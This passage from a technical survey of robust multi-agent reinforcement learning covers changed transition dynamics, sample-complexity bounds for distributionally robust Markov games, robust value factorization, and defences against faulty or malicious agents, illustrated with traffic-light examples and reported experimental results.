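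This division makes the adversary's problem easier to analyse, because SDor chooses among changes of behaviour rather than among all possible sensor readings. Zhou et al. use the theory of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which a learner is rewarded for varying its choices, to prove that SDor's policy converges to a global optimum, and they conclude that this leads to the optimal adversary. RMA3C has no comparable result for its adversaries. However, training against a strong adversary does not by itself make the agents robust, and the proof does not guarantee them a minimum reward under attack. The evidence for ATSA's robustness is therefore experimental, as it is for RMA3C. Zhou et al. tested ATSA in the video game StarCraft II and in simulated autonomous driving, and report that it outperformed earlier methods under various observation errors and still did very well when the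 observations were correct.

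## Changed transition dynamics

A traffic light with perfect detectors can still do badly if cars don't move as they did in the simulator. If rain makes drivers pull away more slowly, for example, a green phase that used to clear eight cars might clear only five. The light observes the remaining queue correctly, but it learned its timing under the old dynamics. The next light did too, so it turns green for eight cars when only five have arrived.

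The transition kernel changes from the nominal $P^0$ to another kernel $P$, while the observation function stays the same. If the agents can see the full state, they can choose their actions separately in each state. This makes the theory easier than for falsified observations, where an equilibrium may not exist. But the agents no longer know exactly where their actions will lead, and a small error in predicting this can change what every agent in a game does.

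### The fishing game

In *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a game between a fisherman and a police officer. In each round the fisherman fishes legally or illegally, and the officer patrols or stays in. The game's state is the number of times the fisherman has been punished, and at 100 he loses his licence.

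Legal fishing gives the fisherman −1 per round. Illegal fishing gives him −20 if he is punished, which happens with probability $p$, and 0 otherwise, for an average of $-20p$. The officer earns 1 by staying in, while a patrol earns him 0 if the fishing is legal and $3-2p$ on average if it is illegal. The outcome of the game therefore depends on whether $20p$ is more or less than 1.

| | City A, $p=0.049$ | City B, $p=0.051$ |
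|---|---|---|
| Fisherman's reward for legal fishing | −1 | −1 |
| Fisherman's reward for illegal fishing | −0.98 | −1.02 |
| Nash equilibrium | Illegal fishing, patrol | Legal fishing, no patrol |
| Result of a long game | Licence lost | No punishments |
| Officer's reward per round | 2.902 | 1 |
| Illegal fishing if $p$ may be 0.005 higher | −1.08 | −1.12 |

The last row shows the robust version, in which each player plans for the worst $p$ within 0.005 of the nominal value. Illegal fishing is now the worse choice in both cities, and they reach the same equilibrium.

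The robust version only moves the tipping point. With the same margin of 0.005, the fisherman switches at a nominal $p$ of 0.045, so two cities at 0.044 and 0.046 would diverge just as A and B did. Using city A's policy in city B lowers the fisherman's reward by only 0.02 per round. Losing the licence does not affect his later rewards, because the game gives the same rewards at 100 punishments as at any other number. The officer's reward changes far more, although only the fisherman was nearly indifferent between his options.

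The game isn't a pure case of changed dynamics either, because $p$ affects the rewards as well as the transitions. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that only its effect on the rewards influences the worst-case values here. The example shows that a tiny change in the environment can flip an equilibrium, but it gives little evidence of how much return agents lose when only the transitions change.

### The distributionally robust Markov game

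The general model starts from a Markov game with $H$ steps and nominal kernel $P^0$, and gives each agent $i$ its own uncertainty set of kernels:

$$\mathcal U_i=\Big\{P:\ \tfrac12\sum_{s'}\big|P_h(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)-P^0_h(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)\big|\le\sigma_i\ \text{ for every } h,s,\mathbf a\Big\}.$$

Here $h$ is the step and $\mathbf a$ is the joint action. The sum, multiplied by one half, is the total-variation distance, the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. With a radius $\sigma_i$ of 0.15, an adversary can move up to 15 percentage points of probability from some next states to others.

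Agent $i$'s robust value $V_i^{\pi,\sigma_i}$ is its worst-case value over $\mathcal U_i$. In a robust Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise its robust value by changing only its own policy. Shi and colleagues describe this as a game among $2n$ players, with one adversary for each of the $n$ agents. The adversaries may choose different kernels, although only one kernel can be the real one. The robust version of a two-player zero-sum game is therefore generally not zero-sum. If the real kernel lies in every agent's set and everyone follows the equilibrium, each agent gets at least its robust value.

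The set $\mathcal U_i$ limits each row of the kernel (the distribution over next states for one step, state and joint action) separately, a property called rectangularity. An adversary can therefore choose the worst distribution in each row regardless of its choices in the others. Real changes seldom affect rows independently. Rain slows cars at all four junctions together, but a rectangular set also contains kernels in which cars move slowly when light 1 is green and fast when it is red. The agents thus guard against combinations that no weather could produce, which can make them too cautious.

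In return, one can find the worst case row by row, working backwards from the last step. This gives the robust Bellman equation:

$$V_{i,h}^{\pi,\sigma_i}(s)=\mathbb E_{\mathbf a\sim\pi_h(s)}\Big[r_{i,h}(s,\mathbf a)+\min_{P:\,\mathrm{TV}(P,\,P^0_{h,s,\mathbf a})\le\sigma_i}\ \sum_{s'}P(s')\,V_{i,h+1}^{\pi,\sigma_i}(s')\Big].$$

Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* that even the single-agent problem can be NP-hard without rectangularity. An efficient general method is therefore unlikely to exist.

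To compute one such minimum, suppose two joint actions of the traffic lights, X and Y, earn light 1 the same immediate reward. The roads are then clear, busy or jammed, with values to light 1 of 10, 8 and 0 from the next step on. The radius is 0.15.

| | Clear (10) | Busy (8) | Jammed (0) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, nominal | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 8.2 |
| X, worst case | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 6.7 |
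| Y, nominal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Y, worst case | 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 6.8 |

The adversary moves the permitted probability from the best possible outcome to the worst state. This lowers the value of X by 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 and that of Y by only 0.15 × 8 = 1.2, so Y is better in the worst case even though X is better under the nominal model. The adversary can jam the roads after Y even though the nominal model gives that outcome zero probability.

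In a game with thousands of states, searching through all distributions would be slow. Shi and colleagues use duality to replace the search with a maximum over a single number $\alpha$, which caps the values of the next states:

$$\max_{\alpha}\Big\{\sum_{s'}P^0(s')\min\big(V(s'),\alpha\big)-\sigma\big(\alpha-\min_{s'}V(s')\big)\Big\}.$$

For X the best cap is 10, which again gives 8.2 − 1.5 = 6.7. A robust backup then takes about as much computation as an ordinary one.

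The DR-NVI algorithm estimates the nominal kernel from samples. Working backwards from the last step, it calculates the robust value of every joint action for every agent in each state and solves the resulting one-shot game. Nash equilibria of such games are hard to compute in general, even for two players, but linear programming can find a coarse correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the table of joint actions. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action and recommends to each agent its own action, and no agent would do better by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations.

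### How many samples a robust equilibrium takes

The size of that table is the main obstacle. Shi and colleagues assume a generative model, which is a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and joint action one asks about. Let $S$ be the number of states and $A_i$ the number of actions of agent $i$, let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $D$ be the smaller of $H$ and $1/\min_i\sigma_i$. DR-NVI then finds an equilibrium in which no agent could gain more than $\varepsilon$ from

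$$\widetilde O\Big(\frac{SH^3D\prod_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)$$

samples, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Their lower bound, below which every algorithm fails on some game, has $\max_i A_i$ in place of the product and is otherwise the same.

With ten agents that have five actions each, the product of the action counts is 9,765,625 and the maximum is 5. The upper bound includes every combination of actions because the algorithm samples every row.

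Robustness doesn't increase the number of samples needed in this setting. The best comparable bound for ordinary Markov games contains $H^4$, and the robust bound contains $H^3D$, which is never larger. If an adversary can send the agents to the worst state with probability $\sigma$ at every step, the advantage of being in a good state doesn't last long. The robust values of any two states therefore differ by at most $1/\sigma$, and values in a narrower range take fewer samples to estimate.

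In ordinary Markov games, agents can learn a coarse correlated equilibrium without the number of samples growing with the product of their action counts. Each agent learns the value of its own actions while the others follow their current policies, and the samples average over the others' choices. For Nash equilibria, the required samples can grow exponentially with the number of agents, even without uncertainty.

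Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, shows with a small example why this averaging fails for robust values. Two next states are worth 0 and 1, the radius is 0.5, and the other agents' random choices lead to either state with equal probability. The robust backup is 0 if the row leads to the first state and 0.5 if it leads to the second, so the average is 0.25. Averaging the two rows first lets the adversary move all of the good state's probability to the bad one, which makes the robust backup 0. Algorithms that learn from one sampled next state at a time implicitly average the rows, so they get the wrong answer.

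### Four ways to remove the product

The first solutions changed the uncertainty set. In a second 2024 paper by Shi and others, agent $i$ averages the nominal kernel over the other agents' actions and allows a total-variation error around the averaged row. Gai and Shi (2026) call this a "fictitious" uncertainty set in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*. With this set, the number of samples needed grows with the sum of the action counts, which is 50 for the ten agents.

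This is a different robustness requirement. In Wang's example it gives 0 instead of 0.25, because the adversary can in effect apply the perturbation allowed for both rows to the one that matters. The set also depends on the policies, so the environments that agent $i$ guards against change when the other agents change their behaviour.

*Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2024) keeps a separate uncertainty set for every joint action but uses a contamination set, $(1-R)P^0+RP'$, in which the next state is drawn from the nominal distribution $P^0$ with probability $1-R$ and from an arbitrary distribution $P'$ with probability $R$. The paper's upper bound also contains the sum of the action counts, has only $\varepsilon^2$ in the denominator, and matches the paper's lower bound up to logarithmic factors when the number of agents is fixed.

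The drawback is a weaker adversary. A contamination backup equals $1-R$ times the nominal expected value plus $R$ times the value of the worst state. Averaging therefore does no harm, but the backup also ranks next-state distributions in the same order as the nominal model. In the traffic example with $R=0.15$, X gets 6.97 and Y gets 6.8, so X still ranks higher. A contamination set can make agents give the future less weight relative to the present reward, but it can't make them prefer the safer of two routes when both give the same immediate reward.

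Gai and Shi study large or infinite state spaces. They describe each pair of a state and an agent's own action by $d$ known features, and assume that the nominal transitions and rewards are linear in these features once the other agents' actions are averaged out. The algorithm samples at most $d(d+1)/2$ well-chosen pairs per agent and fits the rest by regression. It learns a coarse correlated equilibrium from about $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$ samples, a bound that doesn't directly depend on the number of states.

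They use the fictitious set, so their result has the same requirement. It also depends on finding suitable features. If the best available choice is a separate feature for each state and action, $d$ equals $S\max_iA_i$ and the bound contains the cubes of $S$ and $\max_iA_i$, which is worse than the earlier bound for finite games.

Wang removes the product while keeping the standard set. At each state, the agents play the one-step game repeatedly. In each round they draw a joint action from their current mixed strategies, and the simulator returns a batch of next states for that action only. Each agent uses the batch and its own radius to compute its robust backup, then shifts its strategy towards actions that did well. With $n$ next states in the batch, the average error of the backup is at most the range of continuation values divided by $2\sqrt n$, however many states the game has, and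 the algorithm does not need an accurate estimate of every row.

| Method | Uncertainty set | Equilibrium | Samples, up to logarithms | Action factor for ten agents with five actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Standard | Nash or correlated | $SH^3D\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 9,765,625 |
| Shi's second 2024 paper | Fictitious | Coarse correlated | $SH^6D\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^4$ | 50 |
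| Jiao and Li | Contamination | Coarse correlated | $SH^3D\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 50 |
| Gai and Shi | Fictitious, linear features | Coarse correlated | $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$ | Depends on $d$ |
| Wang | Standard | Coarse correlated | $SH^5D^4\max_iA_i/\varepsilon^4$ | 5 |

Wang's bound has a smaller action factor than that of Shi and colleagues, but higher powers of $H$, $D$ and $1/\varepsilon$. It is lower only if the product of the action counts, divided by the largest count, exceeds $H^2D^3/\varepsilon^2$. For the ten agents, this quotient is 1,953,125. In a game of ten steps with a radius of 0.1, the threshold is 100,000 for $\varepsilon=1$ and 10 million for $\varepsilon=0.1$, so Wang's bound is lower only when a rough equilibrium is enough.

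These comparisons ignore large constant factors. With $\varepsilon=1$ and a 5% chance of failure, Wang's formula for the exact number of queries gives more than ten trillion per state in this small game. The result establishes how the required number of queries grows with the number of agents, but nobody could run the algorithm at these settings.

### Learning without a simulator

All these bounds assume a simulator that can produce any situation on request. Agents that learn only from ordinary episodes may never see the states that matter most. For example, in the worst case above, joint action Y leads to a traffic jam, which never happens after Y in the nominal environment. If nothing else causes a jam there either, the agents cannot learn how bad a jam is.

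Farhat and colleagues turn this into an impossibility result. They measure regret, the total over all episodes of what an agent could still gain by changing its policy. In their example, every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes $K$, so the agents get no closer to equilibrium on average. They also prove that regret can grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{K\prod_iA_i}$ even in a game without hidden states.

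Their algorithm, MORNAVI, estimates the nominal kernel from past episodes and adds a bonus to the robust value of joint actions that the agents have rarely tried. This combines pessimism about the environment with optimism about rarely tried actions. Gai and Shi list its regret as growing with $\sqrt K$, again with the product of the action counts under the root. This bound can't hold in the impossible example, so it needs a condition that excludes such hidden states. Gai and Shi describe a common condition under which the lowest robust value is zero, so the agents know how bad the worst state is without visiting it.

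Gai and Shi instead let the training environment produce the transitions that are worst for the agents' current value estimates, much as robotics engineers deliberately train in difficult simulated conditions. Regret then grows with $\sqrt K$, the number of features and the largest action count, but not with the product of the agents' action counts. This brings back much of the reliance on a controllable environment that online learning was supposed to avoid, since a city cannot make its real traffic produce worst-case transitions.

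Traffic light control also has no natural final step. Roch and Wang have studied robust Markov games with the long-run average reward as the objective. A disturbance that reduces the reward once by a fixed amount does not affect this average, while the effect of a permanent change in driving speed is fully reflected in it.

### Robust values for a cooperative team

The methods so far rely on tables or linear features, whereas most practical MARL systems use deep networks. Value factorization is a popular approach for cooperative tasks. During training, the algorithm learns the value of the team's joint actions and splits it into one value function per agent. In operation, each agent picks the action with the highest value given its own history. This works if the individual choices together form the best joint action, a requirement called the individual-global-max principle. VDN satisfies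 it by making the team value a sum of individual values. QMIX allows any combination that increases with each individual value, and QTRAN enforces the requirement through extra terms in the training loss.

*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) shows that making each agent robust separately can break the principle, because the environment that is worst for one agent need not be worst for the team. Suppose agent 1 can be cautious or bold, and agent 2's contribution depends only on the weather.

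| | Dry | Wet |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, cautious | 4 | 4 |
| Agent 1, bold | 10 | 2 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Team, agent 1 cautious | 4 | 13 |
| Team, agent 1 bold | 10 | 11 |

On its own, agent 1 would plan for wet weather and be cautious, since caution then yields 4 and boldness only 2. The team would then get only 4 on a dry day. Dry weather is the team's worst case whichever action agent 1 takes, so agent 1 should be bold, which guarantees the team 10.

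Qu and colleagues therefore define every agent's robust value under a shared environment model, the one worst for the team at its best robust joint action. Several models can meet this definition, because the transitions after other joint actions don't affect the minimum. The agents' individual choices are only certain to match the best robust joint action if the chosen model is also worst after every other joint action, and a rectangular set contains such a model. The theory also assumes that the agents' observations together reveal the full state and that the team value can be split in the required way under every model in the set. If the real environment lies in the set, the robust value is then a guaranteed lower bound, although a trained network only approximates it.

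In training, the change affects just the target that the team value should match. For the contamination set, the target is

$$r+\gamma(1-\rho)\,\mathbb E_{P^0}\big[\max_{\mathbf a'}Q(\mathbf h',\mathbf a')\big],$$

where $\rho$ is the size of the set and $\mathbf h'$ contains the agents' histories at the next step. This is the ordinary target with the discount factor lowered from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-\rho)$. It relies on a "fail state" assumption, which removes the term for the worst state's value. An ordinary algorithm with a well-tuned discount factor would thus be an informative comparison. The total-variation version needs an extra network to estimate the dual variable, and it doesn't reduce to a change of discount.

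The main experiments involve heating and cooling in simulated buildings, where climate and season change the dynamics. The robust and ordinary algorithms were trained in one environment and tested in others, while GroupDR, an earlier robust method, was trained on several. Scores are normalized returns averaged over five training runs, with standard errors given where the shift was largest.

| Test | Method | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
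|---|---|---|---|---|
| New season | Ordinary | 0.877 | 0.895 | 0.816 |
| New season | GroupDR | 0.624 | 0.499 | 0.508 |
| New season | Robust, total variation | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.861 |
| New season | Robust, contamination | 0.869 | 0.911 | 0.825 |
| New season and climate | Ordinary | 0.440 ± 0.040 | 0.478 ± 0.052 | 0.654 ± 0.066 |
| New season and climate | GroupDR | 0.624 ± 0.056 | 0.383 ± 0.053 | 0.520 ± 0.049 |
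| New season and climate | Robust, total variation | 0.627 ± 0.049 | 0.520 ± 0.048 | 0.733 ± 0.026 |
| New season and climate | Robust, contamination | 0.551 ± 0.039 | 0.500 ± 0.075 | 0.682 ± 0.026 |

The total-variation version beat the ordinary algorithm in all six comparisons. Qu and colleagues report gains of 10 to 40% under the combined shift. The total-variation version gained 43% with VDN, 9% with QMIX and 12% with QTRAN, while the contamination version gained only about 4 to 5% with QMIX and QTRAN. Given the standard errors, only the VDN gain is clear under the combined shift, and GroupDR did equally well in that case. Architecture mattered about as much as robustness, since ordinary QTRAN scored higher than robust VDN.

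Choosing the radius requires some knowledge of the likely shift. Qu's group chose it by testing in two environments not used for training. In a StarCraft II scenario, the win rate first rose with $\rho$ and then fell as the agents became too cautious. That test added noise to the observed positions of enemy units without changing the game's dynamics, so it isn't evidence about changed transitions. In several of the building experiments, robust training also improved the score in the training environment, so caution doesn't always reduce performance there.

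### Uncertain rewards

A designer may also be unsure of the rewards. For example, a city might not know exactly how much a minute of waiting should count against an emergency stop. The robust model can account for this by adding an uncertainty set for the reward function. In some cases, this is equivalent to regularization, which adds a penalty on the policy.

Suppose the rewards $r(a)$ in one state may each be wrong by some $\delta(a)$, and the Euclidean length of the vector of errors is at most $\epsilon$. If the adversary chooses the errors knowing the agent's probabilities but not the action it will draw, the worst-case expected reward is

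$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\sum_a\pi(a)\big(r(a)+\delta(a)\big)=\sum_a\pi(a)r(a)-\epsilon\|\pi\|_2 .$$

The penalty $\epsilon\|\pi\|_2$ is largest when the agent always takes the same action, because an agent that randomizes is less exposed to an error in any single reward. For example, if two actions have rewards 1 and 0.9 and $\epsilon=0.5$, always taking the better action guarantees 0.5, while choosing each with equal probability guarantees about 0.6.

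*Roping in Uncertainty*, by McMahan and colleagues, extends this connection to Markov games with a separate uncertainty set for each state. As Wang reports, they also prove that computing a robust Nash equilibrium is hard even when the game has two players, is nominally zero-sum and has uncertainty only in the rewards. An ordinary two-player zero-sum game is easy to solve, but here each player plans for a different error in the rewards, so their worst-case payoffs no longer sum to zero.

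## Faulty and malicious agents

Suppose the detectors are accurate, the cars move as they did in the simulator and the rewards are right, but the controller at junction 2 no longer follows its trained policy. The other three lights learned their timing with a partner that did its share, and nobody tells them that it has stopped. Light 2 is now a *Byzantine* agent, one that may behave arbitrarily, through a fault or an attack, without the others knowing which agent it is. (Byzantine agents can also corrupt a learning process that several agents share, which is a separate problem.)

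How well the other lights can cope depends on what light 2 does instead.

| Condition | What light 2 does | What the other lights can count on |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Stays in one phase | It will do the same thing next second |
| Random | Picks a phase at random every second | Its average behaviour, but no single action |
| Occasional replacement | Follows its policy except for, say, 5% of its actions | It usually cooperates |
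| Learned adversarial policy | Picks whichever phase it has learned will do the most harm | Nothing, since it may react to their countermeasures |

A stopped agent is the easiest to predict, but it can do more harm than one that acts at random. For example, a traffic light stuck on red closes a road completely, while one that changes at random still lets some cars through.

To create an adversarial policy, an attacker trains one agent by reinforcement learning to minimize the reward of a fixed team, as in the learned attacks on observations. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses the same argument as Han and colleagues to prove that a most harmful attacker exists for any fixed team. The attacker can also train the policy against a substitute team and then use it on the real one.

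Random sensor errors in a car count tend to average out over time, but a hostile teammate controlling a traffic light may push in the same harmful direction for a whole episode. It can also respond to the other controllers. For example, if light 3 starts holding green for longer to clear a queue, a hostile controller at light 2 can release its cars later.

The other lights also have to identify the cause of a problem. Light 3 may observe only that fewer cars are arriving, which could be due to a fault at light 2, heavy rain or a quiet afternoon. Even identifying the cause correctly does not undo the damage. Sun and Wang (2026) point out in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* that filtering out false messages does not help when the harm comes from an agent's actions.

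### Preparing for every teammate to turn hostile

M3DDPG, the 2019 algorithm that appeared above as a baseline, prepares each agent for all the others to shift their actions in the jointly most harmful direction, within a small budget. In simplified form, agent $i$ looks for the action that achieves

$$\max_{a^i}\ \min_{\|\delta^j\|\le\epsilon\ \text{for all}\ j\ne i}\ Q^i(s,\,a^i,\,a^{-i}+\delta^{-i}),$$

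where $Q^i$ is the return it expects from a joint action and $\delta^j$ is the change in agent $j$'s action.

An agent can become overcautious by planning for more faulty neighbours than it will face. Suppose traffic light 1 can either join a "green wave" with its three neighbours or time its phases independently. Independent timing is worth 5 whatever the neighbours do. The green wave is worth 10 if they all cooperate, minus 2 for each neighbour whose timing is slightly off. If light 1 plans for all three to be slightly off, it values the wave at 4 and chooses independent timing. But if only one neighbour is ever off, the wave is worth 8, so light 1 loses 3 points by timing its phases independently.

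The small budget also leaves out fully hostile neighbours, so M3DDPG prepares agents for too many adversaries, each of them too weak. Li and colleagues found that a larger budget kept the algorithm from converging in fully cooperative tasks, so they used the largest one that still allowed the best cooperation. M3DDPG was also designed to make small changes to continuous actions such as forces. Because a discrete action such as switching a traffic light's phase can't be changed slightly, Li's group had to perturb the action probabilities in discrete tasks.

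### Hidden types and beliefs

Li and colleagues instead let each agent estimate who is hostile. Their model, the Bayesian adversarial robust Dec-POMDP, gives every agent $i$ a hidden type $\theta^i$, which is 0 if the agent is loyal and 1 if an attacker controls it. The types are set at the start of an episode and stay fixed until it ends. Every agent's policy proposes an action $a^i_t$, but the environment executes

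$$\bar a^i_t=(1-\theta^i)\,a^i_t+\theta^i\,\hat a^i_t,$$

where $\hat a^i_t$ comes from the attacker's policy $\hat\pi$. The attacker knows all the types. A loyal agent has only its own history $H^i_t$ of observations and actions, from which it forms a belief $b^i_t=p(\theta\mid H^i_t)$.

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds. For a single suspect whose actions the agent can see, it is

$$\frac{b_{t+1}}{1-b_{t+1}}=\frac{b_t}{1-b_t}\cdot\frac{P(\text{action}\mid\text{adversary})}{P(\text{action}\mid\text{loyal})}.$$

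Suppose light 1 starts with a 10% belief that light 2 is hostile, which is odds of 1 to 9. If light 2 then takes an action four times as likely from an adversary as from a loyal controller, the odds become 4 to 9, a belief of about 31%. A second such action raises the odds to 16 to 9, or 64%.

In the green-wave example, light 1 should still cooperate after one suspicious action, because the wave is worth 0.69 × 10 = 6.9 on average. After two, its average value falls to 3.6, so independent timing is better.

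The model has two solution concepts, which differ in the probabilities that the agents use. In an *ex ante* equilibrium, the agents weigh the types by the probabilities fixed before play, and in an *ex interim* equilibrium by their current beliefs:

$$\text{ex ante:}\quad \max_\pi\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta(s)\qquad\qquad \text{ex interim:}\quad \max_\pi\sum_\theta p(\theta\mid H)\,\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta(s)$$

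$V_\theta(s)$ is the team's expected return from state $s$ if the agents' types are $\theta$. If light 1 evaluated its policy ex ante, it would keep the probability that light 2 is hostile at 10% and the value of the green wave at 9, even after light 2 had misbehaved for an hour.

Li's definition makes ex ante planning look worse than it has to be. Its ex ante agents do badly because they never update the probabilities, not because they plan early. A planner who knew the attacker's policy could choose the team's responses to every possible history in advance, and the best such plan would already react to suspicious actions as Bayes' rule requires.

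### What the theorems require

Li and colleagues assume a single attacker, who takes over one agent per episode and cannot switch partway through. The team's policies are fixed during the attack. Li and colleagues describe several hostile agents or intermittent attacks as straightforward extensions, but do not work them out.

According to the paper, both kinds of equilibrium exist if the numbers of agents, states, observations and actions are finite, the policies are stationary, and the set of types is compact (here, closed and bounded). The agents may have to randomize, because an equilibrium in deterministic policies may not exist.

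The existence theorem can be relied on only if the agents' histories reveal the state. Its proof adapts a theorem about games in which every player can see the state, but the agents here see only part of it. Read literally, the definition requires a policy that, for each history, is best from every state. No policy can satisfy this if two states produce the same history but call for different actions.

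The second result is that, if there are finitely many types, each with a non-zero prior probability, the ex interim equilibrium policy does at least as well as the ex ante one against the worst attacker as time goes to infinity. The proof relies on the agents' beliefs converging to the true types. Once an agent knows who is hostile, a policy made for that case can't be worse than one made for an average of cases.

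Many tasks end long before that limit matters. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward received after 500 steps is worth less than 1% of the same reward received immediately. The theorem does not establish which policy is better during the early steps, when the agents are still unsure which other agents to trust.

### A patient attacker

An attacker can also prevent the beliefs from converging. Suppose light 2's actions are either suspicious or normal. An adversary takes suspicious actions 80% of the time and a loyal controller 20%, so each suspicious action multiplies the odds that light 2 is an adversary by four, and each normal action divides them by four. If the attacker behaves normally three times, light 1's belief falls from 10% to less than 0.2%. Raising the belief to 64% then takes five suspicious actions instead of two. The attacker could also alternate between normal and suspicious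 actions and keep the belief between 3% and 31% indefinitely.

Light 1 makes this mistake because its model of the adversary is wrong. If the model specified that this attacker always starts with three normal actions, those actions would be equally likely from either type, and the belief would stay at 10%. But a defender rarely knows the attacker's policy, and even knowing it would not reveal the attacker before its first harmful action.

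An attacker does no harm while it cooperates, so waiting to attack makes most sense when a single action can do great damage. For example, a controller might behave perfectly until an ambulance approaches, when the other agents may have no time to update their beliefs.

### EIR-MAPPO under learned attacks

Li and colleagues built the EIR-MAPPO algorithm to find an ex interim equilibrium. In half of the training episodes all agents are loyal, and in the other half the attacker controls one agent chosen at random. The simulator provides the agents' true types, which serve as labels for training a recurrent network (one with a memory) to estimate each agent's belief from its history. The policy receives this belief as an additional input. Once deployed, the agents have no labels and rely on the network's estimates.

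The attacker trains more often than the team, which updates its policy once for every ten rounds of attacker training in the smallest task and once for every five in the other two. In RMA3C, by contrast, the adversaries learned more slowly than the agents. Li's group prove that training the attacker faster than the team converges to an equilibrium, assuming, among other things, that a globally stable equilibrium exists. They leave convergence under less restrictive assumptions as an open problem.

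Li and colleagues' tests are stricter than those of RMA3C in one respect. They froze the finished policies and belief networks and then trained new attackers against them, so an attacker could in principle have learned to wait before attacking. They trained attackers against each agent in turn, with five random seeds. The tasks were the two-state game by Han and colleagues, played for 100 rounds; Level-Based Foraging, where agents combine their strength to collect food; and a StarCraft II battle of four marines against three, in which the attacker controlled one of the four.

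In the two-state game, two loyal agents can earn 100. A loyal agent with a hostile partner can still average 50 by tossing a coin, because the partner can't predict the outcome. EIR-MAPPO came close to this level, and to the highest reward achievable under attack in the other two tasks (1.0 in foraging and 20 in StarCraft). It did about as well as a version that received the true types, and without an attacker it cooperated about as well as ordinary MAPPO.

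The StarCraft replays suggest how the other algorithms fail. MADDPG and M3DDPG agents followed a hostile marine that walked away from the battle, leaving one marine to face three enemies alone. In a team trained with the ex ante method, the hostile marine moved forward and two wounded agents retreated, apparently expecting it to cover for them. The enemy then killed another wounded marine. EIR-MAPPO's agents kept concentrating their fire and protecting the weakest.

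These results do not show that the beliefs caused the improvement. The published settings list memoryless policy networks for the MAPPO-based methods, including the ex ante baseline. Only EIR-MAPPO also has a recurrent belief network, so removing the beliefs also removes the memory. A baseline with an ordinary recurrent policy would show how much the explicit beliefs add.

The foraging and StarCraft tasks also rule out the crudest forms of sabotage. The experimenters turned off collisions in the foraging task, so an attacker can't block other agents, and StarCraft doesn't let marines shoot their allies. A hostile traffic light, however, can block a road. Li and colleagues report overall gains of 5.81% to 25.45% over the baselines, but these figures average over several kinds of disturbance, including false observations, so they don't measure resistance to learned attacks alone.

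### Attacks that move from agent to agent

The assumption of one fixed attacked agent leaves an obvious gap. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, first attack one agent and then the teammates that come to its aid. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. A prediction model estimates how much an attack would lower the team's expected return for each starting time over the next 20 steps. The attacker is most likely to strike when the estimated loss is greatest.
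2. At the chosen step, it picks an agent at random and replaces its action with the one that lowers the team's expected return the most.
3. It calculates which teammates' values for their own actions would change most in response. These are the agents most likely to help.
4. For the next three steps, it replaces the actions of those teammates in the same way.

This attacker needs the team's value network, the true state and every agent's intended actions, whereas Li's attacker can access only one agent's observations during the test.

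WALL, the corresponding defence, trains the team against Wolfpack attacks. Lee and colleagues compared it with other methods built on the QMIX algorithm in six StarCraft scenarios, using five random seeds. One baseline, ERNIE, is Bukharin and colleagues' regularization method, which trains policies to respond smoothly to small changes. Another, ROMANCE, trains against a varied population of attackers, each of which targets one agent at a time. The table below gives average win rates in percent, and its "single-agent" column shows results against attackers of this kind.

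| Training method | No attack | Random attack | Learned single-agent attack | Wolfpack attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, no defence | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random attacks | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| ERNIE | 99.1 | 82.7 | 76.0 | 50.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

The undefended team's win rate fell most in the larger battles. With eight marines, a single Wolfpack attack lasting four steps cut it from 97.6% to 11.4%. But Wolfpack isn't always the strongest attack. In one scenario with three agents, the undefended team won 84.4% of its battles against Wolfpack and only 72.4% against the single-agent attackers.

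Part of Wolfpack's advantage comes from replacing more actions within the same budget, which counts time steps under attack, not replaced actions. In four steps, a single-agent attacker can replace four actions, while Wolfpack with three follow-up targets can replace ten. The choice of targets and timing also matters, because a version that picks both the follow-up agents and the moment of attack at random did less harm in the two scenarios Lee and colleagues examined.

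WALL's results against random and single-agent attacks are encouraging because it had not trained against either. Its 93.4% under Wolfpack attacks is weaker evidence because the test attackers, though from separate training runs, were produced by the same method as those in WALL's training. ROMANCE also did well against its own kind of attacker, with 87.5%, but dropped to 59.1% against a new kind.

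Lee's group did not test EIR-MAPPO. Its beliefs could be a disadvantage against Wolfpack, because an agent that correctly identified the first victim would keep suspecting it after the attacker switched to others.

### Training with faults where they matter

Most malfunctions are not deliberate, and a team that trains against a constant attacker may become too cautious to do its task. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces MARTA, a method that makes agents fail only in selected situations. The paper, previously titled *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints*, appeared at ICML 2026.

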